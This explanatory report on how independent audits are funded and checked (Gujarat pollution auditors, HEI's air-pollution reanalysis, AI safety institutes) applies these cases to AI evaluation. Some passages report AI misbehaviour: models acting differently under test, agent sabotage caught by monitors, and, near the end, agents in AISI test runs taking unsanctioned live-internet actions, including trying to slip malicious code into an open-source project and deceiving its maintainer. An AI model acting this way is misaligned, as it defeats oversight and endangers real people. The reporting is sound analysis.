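In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that people can't sue Monsanto under state law for failing to print a cancer warning that the EPA didn't require. The ruling was about labels, not whether Roundup causes cancer (KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *SCOTUS*, it applies at least where the EPA has evaluated the risk itself. The EPA's choice of studies can therefore affect whether an injured person has a case. In November a Missouri judge approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion for other claims, though Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer (WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*).

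The same month, the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), a federal research institute, released three papers that hadn't yet been peer reviewed. It had planned them as a hazard assessment of both glyphosate and finished weedkillers (Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues, 2026, *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol*). Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* reports that the papers found an association with blood and lymphatic cancers in people and with tumours in animals. The researchers wrote that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and didn't appear in every study. Health Nerd (2026) replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* that the papers contained no new data and showed little evidence of a link.

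There are political interests on both sides. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of glyphosate, heads the department that requested the NIEHS work, while President Trump has signed an order to increase American production of the chemical.

The EPA currently has no valid assessment of glyphosate's effects on human health, because a court struck down that part of its earlier decision in 2022. A new assessment is due in early 2027 (Neeley's *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (2026)) and will cover finished products and people who use them at work (National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026)). If the EPA still finds cancer unlikely, its earlier focus on food and the pure chemical probably explains less of the disagreement than Benbrook thinks. If it reaches a different conclusion, the cause will be harder to identify,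 because the EPA will also have considered new studies.

### Choices for an AI evaluation lab

Testing what a model can do when a skilled person removes its safeguards is close to a hazard assessment, while estimating how often people will cause harm with the finished product is a risk assessment. IARC's reason for studying hazards applies strongly to AI, since a developer may connect a model to new tools after the test, or somebody may steal it and remove the safeguards. But capability tests alone can't estimate how likely harm is, which a lab must know to weigh risks against benefits, so it should report both kinds of assessment and label each one clearly.

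It should also say whether it tested the model or the product. Filters can make a product safer than the underlying model, while internet access can make it more dangerous.

The harder choice is whether to admit a developer's confidential data. A hypothetical lab wants to know how often people who seek dangerous biological help from a model get it. Before looking at any results, it decides to report a serious problem if the rate is above 1%. It then finds these studies.

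| Hypothetical studies | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, by outside researchers | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Confidential, by the developer | 40,000 | 40 | 0.1% |
| All | 42,000 | 240 | 0.6% |

The lab reports a serious problem if it admits only published studies, but not if it admits everything and adds up the attempts. The developer could push the overall rate below 0.2% by running another 100,000 easy tests that all fail, much as dozens of bacterial tests lengthened the list of negative results for glyphosate.

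Now suppose the lab can read the developer's full records and finds that trained specialists made only 500 of the 40,000 attempts but achieved all 40 successes, a rate of 8%. The outside researchers had also used specialists, so in both sets of studies specialists succeeded 8% to 10% of the time. The developer's records also show that ordinary users failed in all 39,500 of their attempts. The lab no longer has to choose which group of researchers to believe, but it still has to estimate how many specialists would try.

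This suggests that a lab should admit confidential data only when its staff can examine the underlying records and repeat some of the tests. A developer's summary doesn't meet that standard, even if a journal has published it. The lab could also ask developers to register tests before running them, so that they can't quietly drop bad results. It should publish the conclusions it reaches both with and without the confidential data.

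Readers outside the lab would still have to trust its account of the records. Since 2021 the European Union has published most of the safety studies that companies submit with applications to sell pesticides. The lab couldn't always do the same, because the details of a successful attack might help someone repeat it, and developers may insist on redactions for their own reasons. But it could let a second team reanalyse the raw data in private, as the Health Effects Institute has done in disputes over air pollution.

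## A randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies that tested glyphosate got far fewer positive results than academics did, but the two groups also ran different tests, so it's hard to say how much of the gap came from money. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports clearer evidence from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that randomly changed the incentives of factories' pollution auditors.

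### The old system

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Every year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visited three times, took readings from the wastewater and the chimney, and wrote a report. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

The court had tried to prevent abuse. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But hardly anyone checked their work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the readings. An auditor who wrote down an acceptable number could charge less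 and please the client.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable. Industry had gone to court to have the audits scrapped, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

### The trial and its results

The trial ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

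Under the new rules, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The auditor got a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

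Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85%. The researchers used this gap of 29 percentage points to measure false reports of compliance. Under the new rules, the gap was 23 points, or about 80%, smaller.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings for dust and soot put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Real pollution varies widely, so the clustering suggests that auditors were inventing readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules didn't end the practice, since 39% of auditors' readings still fell in that range, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

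The plants may have caused some of the original gap by cheating, since they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. But auditors still booked their visits under the new rules, so such cheating can't easily explain why the gap shrank so much.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the new rules didn't work by attracting more honest auditors, either.

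About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for pollution just over the limit. The estimated effect also depends heavily on a few extreme readings under the old rules, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

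The trial therefore gives much stronger evidence that the new rules made auditors more honest than that they made most plants cleaner.

### Why no single part gets the credit

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Testing every combination of the four changes would split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for reliable estimates.

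The parts also affect one another. Suppose a false report gains an auditor $G$ in future business and saved work. The auditor has a probability $s$ of getting caught and would then lose $L$. Lying pays if

$$G > sL.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $G$ is 30,000 rupees, $L$ is 100,000 and $s$ is 1%. The expected loss from lying is only 1,000 rupees, so lying pays. If repeat checks raise $s$ to 20%, the expected loss rises to 20,000, but lying still pays. It also pays if random assignment cuts $G$ to 10,000 but there are no repeat checks. With both changes, an auditor would risk an expected 20,000 to gain 10,000, and should tell the truth. Neither change is enough alone in this example, so the result can't be credited to one or the other.

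Higher pay has a similar problem, because without checks auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. A well-paid auditor has more to lose when there are checks.

Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonuses, so another change at the same time could have contributed. A government that copied only the central pool shouldn't expect an 80% fall in false reports.

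### What a second team could repeat in AI

Much of an AI evaluation lab's work can be checked by repeating it, as a pollution reading can. A second team can run the same test on the same version of a model, with the same tools and time limits. The results will vary a little because a model can respond differently to the same request, but large differences can still be detected. If one team gets dangerous help from a model in 2 of 200 attempts and another in 12 of 200, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times.

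A second team can also check whether a safeguard ran by reading the logs or by sending forbidden requests to see whether the filter stops them. Some commitments are just as easy to check. If a developer promised evaluators 20 days with a model before release, somebody can compare the date they got access with the release date.

These checks should be unannounced, as they were in Gujarat. If the second team uses an ordinary customer account, the developer can't prepare a specially cautious version of the model for them. But a model, unlike a chimney, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Both teams could then get the same reassuring score and be wrong about how the model behaves outside tests.

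Nobody can repeat a probability of catastrophe in this way. Suppose one team puts the risk at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 10%. The chance of getting through ten years safely is

$$0.999^{10} \approx 99\% \quad\text{or}\quad 0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

Someone who first found the two estimates equally plausible should still give the higher one a probability of about 26% after ten safe years. If the higher estimate was right, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years was 65%. AI would also have changed so much by then that the original estimates might no longer apply.

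Bonuses for accuracy could do harm in an AI evaluation lab. Gujarat's auditors earned more for agreeing with the colleges, which made sense because the colleges had measured the actual pollution. But a forecaster who earned more for agreeing with a second forecaster would have a reason to repeat what most experts already believe.

The same goes for forecasts of large benefits, such as cures that don't exist yet, and for weighing risks against benefits. A second team could still repeat some of the measurements behind an estimate. For example, if a lab thinks catastrophe is unlikely because a monitoring system catches 99% of an AI agent's attempts at sabotage, another team can test that figure. If they confirm it, the two teams might still disagree about the probability of catastrophe, but they would agree on how often the system catches sabotage.

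### Who chooses and pays under American AI laws

American lawmakers have started to write rules for AI audits. Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026, and California passed SB 813 and AB 1405. Outside government, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a fund that would hire assessors on behalf of the whole industry.

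| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Usually the developer |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified | The audited company may pay |
| Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | The fund | The fund, mostly with developers' money |

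Illinois comes closest to Gujarat's old system. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and be free of financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to state officials. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat also required qualified auditors and threatened to punish false reports, and its auditors still had a reason to please the plants that hired them.

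Illinois auditors also have nothing like Gujarat's fixed pollution limits. The state modelled much of its law on California's SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, and under SB 53 developers write their own safety frameworks. An honest auditor could therefore find that a developer had fully followed a weak framework.

Under California's SB 813, a state agency will set criteria for designating expert auditors by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. Developers have some reason to volunteer, because an audit that follows the agency's standards counts as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from AI. But developers with the most to hide may not volunteer. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of the plants in the trial didn't submit one in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among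 them.

The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows auditors to accept "reasonable market rates" from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out the crudest form of bribery, but an auditor can still hope that a favourable report will bring another contract next year. Market rates also offer little protection if companies are looking for lenient auditors, since Gujarat's market rate was too low to pay for the measurements.

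AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors can't review their own work, and their reports must describe any important gaps in their access. They must also keep their evidence for ten years, which would help a second team, though neither California law provides for one. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes earlier drafts that would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could still be lenient with a company in the hope of joining it later.

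In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to have independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Six representatives from both parties sponsor the bill. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is its referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

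### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie's proposal would stop developers from choosing their own assessors, as they often do now. Each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, into a fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, rotate assessors between companies after a set period, and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

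Paying assessors from a shared fund would copy the central payment in the Gujarat trial, but not its random assignment or systematic repeat checks. The fund's managers would choose the assessors, so developers might try to influence the managers instead. No single plant mattered much in Gujarat, but if five developers contributed equally to the fund, one could remove a fifth of its budget by leaving. Making contributions compulsory would reduce this risk, as would adding public money, which makes the Health Effects Institute less dependent on industry.

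The fund could follow the trial's design more closely by choosing assessors at random from a qualified list and reserving some of its budget for unannounced repeat tests, but it might struggle to fill the list. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, whereas Malackowski and Malackowski argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the profession Illinois needs doesn't exist yet. For some dangerous capabilities, only a few organisations can run the tests, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client is costly. A longer assignment would also give the developer more time to win the auditor over, so a team that never works for that developer should do the repeat tests.

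## The Health Effects Institute and joint funding by regulator and industry

Koivula and Tlaie's fund would get most of its money from developers. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, has instead split its costs between vehicle makers and their regulator, the EPA, since 1980. The two sides had disagreed about how much harm exhaust fumes did, and each had reason to doubt research the other had paid for. According to HEI, the head of the EPA and industry chief executives agreed in 1978 and 1979 that there had to be "a better way to produce science we can trust".

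### How HEI keeps sponsors away from the findings

The EPA and the vehicle makers normally each pay about half of the institute's budget. In 2000 the industry half came from 28 companies. The average company therefore paid less than 2% of the budget and couldn't do much damage by withdrawing its funding, whereas the EPA could, because it pays its half alone.

Both sides have to agree on the board's members, and neither side controls it. This keeps out anyone either side considers hostile, though it may also keep out people whose strong views are right. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had removed, and he served until 2001.

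The board appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. One chooses which studies to fund, and the other reviews the finished work and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. Because the reviewers didn't choose the study, they have no reason to defend it. HEI publishes every result with the commentary, so a sponsor can't suppress a study it dislikes.

However, sponsors do influence which questions HEI studies. HigherGov, a database of government grants, lists HEI's main objective as funding research on needs that its public and private sponsors have identified. Equal funding doesn't help get a question studied if neither sponsor wants it answered.

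HEI also needed time to build a reputation. When Congress's auditors examined it in 1986, it had 49 projects under way and had finished only four (GAO, *Air Quality Standards*). It has since published corrections as well as findings. In 2002 researchers found a problem in the statistical model behind most studies of daily changes in pollution and health, and HEI published new calculations in *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003).

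### Access to confidential records

HEI's main test concerned fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society (ACS) study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989. Among the 50 cities with data on fine particles, death rates were 17% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

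The EPA relied partly on these studies when it set national limits on fine particles in 1997. Critics suspected that smoking, lack of exercise or something else about the dirtier cities explained the deaths. People in industry and Congress wanted independent analysts to see the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

In April 1997 Harvard asked HEI to organise a reanalysis and offered it the data, and the ACS later did the same. Both were under pressure to give other analysts access, and sharing the records with a single trusted team was probably easier to accept than releasing them to everyone. An AI developer might make the same choice if the alternative were compulsory disclosure.

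The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) reports that the board appointed nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but not everyone who had criticised them. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about the evidence, and another critic, Frederick Lipfert, sat on a separate advisory board. Their involvement made it hard for other critics to complain that nobody on their side had monitored the work.

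Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The experts looked for conflicts of interest on both sides, such as research meant to support a position on the EPA's limits, close collaboration with the original researchers, or a role in writing the EPA's review of the evidence. They chose a team from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on the data. Krewski's team could use the original records in a secure computing facility but had to return or destroy its copies afterwards. The original researchers kept ownership of the data and answered questions about their methods. They took no part in the new analysis but could publish comments alongside it. HEI presented the plan for public comment that April, which made it harder for anyone to switch later to methods that gave a more convenient answer.

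### What Krewski's team found

A separate group of auditors checked a sample of the data and found a few errors in how the original researchers had coded or included participants. Correcting these errors barely changed the results. Nobody could audit the ACS pollution data, so Krewski's team built a new set from historical measurements and got essentially the same results.

The team then repeated the original calculations. The risk ratios below compare death rates in the most and least polluted cities.

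| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original risk ratio | Reanalysed risk ratio | Reanalysed ratio per 10 micrograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| ACS | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.07 |

The last column, which isn't from the reanalysis, puts the two studies on the same scale by assuming that each extra microgram multiplies the death rate by the same factor, so the Six Cities figure is $1.28^{10/18.6} \approx 1.14$. Krewski's team reproduced both studies almost exactly, but the studies' estimates of how dangerous the particles are still differ by a factor of two. Repeating a calculation can catch mistakes and some kinds of fraud, but it can't show which of two sound studies is closer to the truth.

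The team also tested whether the results held up when it changed the analysis. Adding factors that the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, had little effect. When the team allowed for the fall in particle levels during the Six Cities Study, the link between particles and deaths became much weaker but remained statistically significant. In the ACS data, allowing for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel, also weakened the link. Sulfur dioxide had its own association with deaths, which persisted whatever other factors the team included.

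Neighbouring cities caused a further problem, because they tend to have similar air and similar death rates. Suppose the 50 cities formed ten groups of five, the cities in each group had identical air, and the unexplained differences in their death rates had a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The 50 cities would then give only as much information as

$$\frac{50}{1+4\times0.5} \approx 17$$

independent ones. Krewski's team tried several ways of allowing for this, and all of them reduced the estimated effect of pollution without eliminating it. HEI's reviewers warned that such adjustments might go too far for particles, which spread across whole regions. AI evaluators face a version of the same problem when they test ten models that a developer built from one base model and count them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

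Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant may have contributed to the deaths. The reviewers agreed and added that no single study of this kind can establish the cause.

### From bad science to "secret science"

The finding was more persuasive because half of HEI's usual funding came from companies that stood to lose from it. Suppose a sceptic in industry gives the original studies an even chance of being right, and expects any competent team to confirm a correct study 90% of the time. If he thinks a team funded only by the EPA would also confirm a wrong study 50% of the time, its confirmation should raise his confidence to $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or 64%. If he thinks joint funding cuts the chance of confirming a wrong study to 10%, confirmation should raise his confidence to 90%.

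The EPA continued to regulate fine particles, and later researchers extended the work, including in a study described by DieselNet that followed the ACS participants for 18 years. But some critics never accepted the reanalysis. Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* objected that the ACS had collected its data through 70,000 volunteers who questioned their friends and neighbours, and that nobody had verified the answers. In the reanalysed data, people who exercised heavily died at the same rate as those who didn't exercise, which the commentary took as a sign of poor data.

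This criticism is partly fair, because no reanalysis can correct the data from a bad questionnaire. But unreliable exercise data could explain the result only if people in more polluted cities were also much less active, or differed in some other way that the researchers had missed. The Six Cities researchers also studied a different group of people and found a larger effect.

The argument then moved from whether the studies were right to whether the government should use research whose data the public can't see. In August 2013 a House committee voted to subpoena the data from the EPA. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies with unavailable data, and a court threw it out within a month. HEI had given the critics an independent check, but they wanted everyone to have access, which no intermediary could provide without breaking the promise to participants. Critics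 of glyphosate have similarly complained about companies' unpublished studies, so people on either side of a dispute may demand openness when the hidden data favour their opponents.

### HEI's money and standing in 2025 and 2026

In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for the Health Effects Institute's (HEI's) air-pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of this combined funding fell from 45% to 30%. The EPA also more than doubled its payments for HEI's separate energy research, to $5.1 million, so its total contribution rose slightly. But the *HEI Annual Report 2025* shows that HEI ran a $2.5 million deficit, its second in a row, and that its net assets fell to $5.9 million, from $10.6 million two years earlier.

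A new EPA grant to HEI, worth $15 million over five years, began in September 2025. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The new money comes from the EPA office that writes air-pollution rules. The agency's research office, long one of HEI's sponsors, was breaking up by the time the grant began, according to E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*. HigherGov's entry for the grant lists both clean air and "bringing back American auto jobs" among its goals.

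A change in what the EPA wants could matter more to HEI than the smaller grant. In 2024 the agency lowered the annual limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The next year, under President Trump, it asked a court to strike down the new limit, as industry groups already had. HEI's funding makes it credible because its sponsors want different answers. If both want weaker rules, splitting the funding equally protects HEI's independence much less.

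The court upheld the limit in June 2026, and another court has ordered the EPA to announce by February 2027 which areas meet it, according to Steven Jones's *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (2026). Health and environmental groups quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard* say the EPA never disputed the underlying science. They had an interest in saying so, but if they are right, the change of government has done more harm to HEI's funding than to the standing of the evidence.

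### Deaths on one side and driving on the other

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because it considers the estimates too uncertain. KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) notes that the first rule to use this approach, on power plant turbines, still gives industry's costs in dollars. As in Gryphon's report on virus research, the benefits have no number, which makes them easy to treat as zero.

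The EPA had estimated that the 2024 limit could prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. At $10 million per life, the figure Charles Jones uses, that would be worth $45 billion, and still $4.5 billion if the estimate were ten times too high. The EPA has a point about "false precision" (quoted in HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules*, 2026), but it could have published a range.

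HEI can't settle this argument, because it studies the harm from pollution and doesn't weigh it against the benefits of driving. It didn't have to for the limits on fine particles, because American law forbids the EPA to consider costs when setting them. Better evidence about deaths could therefore largely determine those limits. No similar law requires an AI evaluation lab to ignore the benefits of a model that might cause a catastrophe.

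HEI also had deaths to count, unlike anyone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. A jointly funded lab could still use HEI's method to audit a developer's test results or the logs of an incident. But HEI's final report came more than three years after Harvard's letter, which is too slow for models that change within months.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

One new AI body also takes money from the companies it assesses. In May 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to test the AI products children use. *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the institute has a budget of $20 million a year, which is more than HEI's entire income in 2025. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and philanthropists such as the Walton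 family, but no regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI compete, but both would benefit from lenient standards, so only the philanthropists' money counterbalances theirs.

The institute acknowledges that "some of our funders make AI products that we test" (Common Sense Media, *We're crash-testing AI*). It promises that funders have no say in its research and that it has complete editorial control over what it publishes. Current employees and affiliates of funders also can't serve as advisers (Common Sense Media, 2026). These are good rules, but the launch announcement doesn't describe anything like HEI's separate review committee or its board, which both sides had to approve.

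The institute's parent also campaigns for laws, sometimes with the companies it rates. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced joint support for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI.

In October the institute rated a funder's product, ChatGPT for Teens, an "unacceptable risk". Its researchers had tested more than 4,000 prompts, and psychiatrists judged that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis response. The chatbot gave a hotline number for 23% of these, compared with 33% for the version teenagers had used before, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. If the testers ran each prompt once on each version, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40.

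The rating is good evidence that OpenAI's money didn't buy a favourable verdict in this case, but weaker evidence about future verdicts. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists earlier ratings of "high risk" for ChatGPT-5, "moderate risk" for Anthropic's Claude, and "unacceptable" for Grok, whose maker, unlike the other two, isn't among the named funders. These are far too few products to show whether funding affects ratings.

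The institute doesn't assess the probability of a catastrophe, and its rating doesn't show whether the chatbot does more harm than good. On the day the report came out, OpenAI announced that nearly 1.2 million teenagers had used its interactive maths and science visuals in one week. Parents therefore had the institute's evidence of harm and the company's usage figure, but nothing that compared the two.

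OpenAI also disputes the tests. Researchers had linked teenagers' accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but the parents got few or no alerts. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). The institute replied that it had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the features were live (Yeni Şafak, *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*). Both could be right, because OpenAI says alerts can take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account. This delay doesn't obviously affect the hotline results.

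HEI's approach would suit this dispute well. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, says he hopes OpenAI will share its data with outside researchers. A team that both sides accepted could use the logs to find out when the alerts became active on each account, then link new accounts and repeat the conversations a day later.

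## Government evaluation labs in Britain and the United States

A government can avoid the Youth AI Safety Institute's conflict of interest by paying for a lab with public money. Britain and the United States each set up such a lab, originally called an AI safety institute. In 2025 the British lab became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

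Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI test the most capable models for dangers, but neither weighs those dangers against the models' benefits. AISI has published an embarrassing account of its tests. CAISI has lost two directors and mostly stopped publishing.

### New names and priorities

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The international network of such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

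Despite its new name, AISI still studies whether models deceive people and act against their operators' intentions, which is much broader than protecting computers from hackers. The American change went further. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

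Loss of control was not clearly among those priorities, but CAISI has since returned to it. In October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules without being told to. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices apply during training and evaluation, and include using independent auditors and strictly limiting network access.

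CAISI has little money for this work. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Even the Youth AI Safety Institute has twice as much as CAISI.

### What public money doesn't buy

Auditors in Gujarat had to please the factories that paid them. Developers don't pay AISI or CAISI, but they still choose whether to let the labs test a model before release.

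By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This is much better access than an ordinary customer gets. But the agreements are voluntary, which is one reason Hatheway doesn't consider CAISI's evaluations independent of industry.

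An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June shows the developers' bargaining power. It asks them to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An independent evaluation often needs 20 working days, according to the AEF-1 standard. Thirty days include about 21 working days, while 14 days include only 10.

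Suppose a lab publishes one harsh report a year on each of five developers, and each report has a 10% chance of making that developer withdraw for good. The chance that a given developer still cooperates after five years is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the lab should expect to lose about two of the five, whereas a lenient lab would keep them all. Public funding would not change this, but a law requiring developers to give the lab access would.

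Even without such a law, a government can press developers in ways a private evaluator cannot. In June Anthropic switched off a new model, Fable 5, after a White House directive. Officials worried that users could get around its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS News. Developers therefore have some reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers. But this power belongs to the White House, which can also use it to press CAISI.

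The administration has already intervened in CAISI's appointments. In April 2026 the AI researcher Collin Burns lost his job as director after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. A former employee of a developer may have a conflict of interest when he tests its models. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". An outsider can't tell whether officials were protecting CAISI from Anthropic's influence or punishing someone for his connection to the company. A published rule on past employment, applied before anyone is hired, would have made their motive clearer.

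Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST now runs CAISI as acting director.

### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI's *Incident Report*, released in August 2026, is the best evidence that a public lab can publish unwelcome findings. AISI had been comparing two simulated computer networks by giving AI agents a hacking challenge on them. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations.

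There were 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. The underlying rate could be higher or lower, because chance matters a lot in so few runs. With $\hat p = 10/122$, $n = 122$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of

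$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\approx 4.5\%\ \text{to}\ 14.4\%.$$

The average hides large differences between the models. The table applies the same formula to each of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
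| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% therefore depends heavily on how often AISI used Mythos 5. If AISI had run every model the same number of times, and each had kept its own rate, the average would have been about 3.4%.

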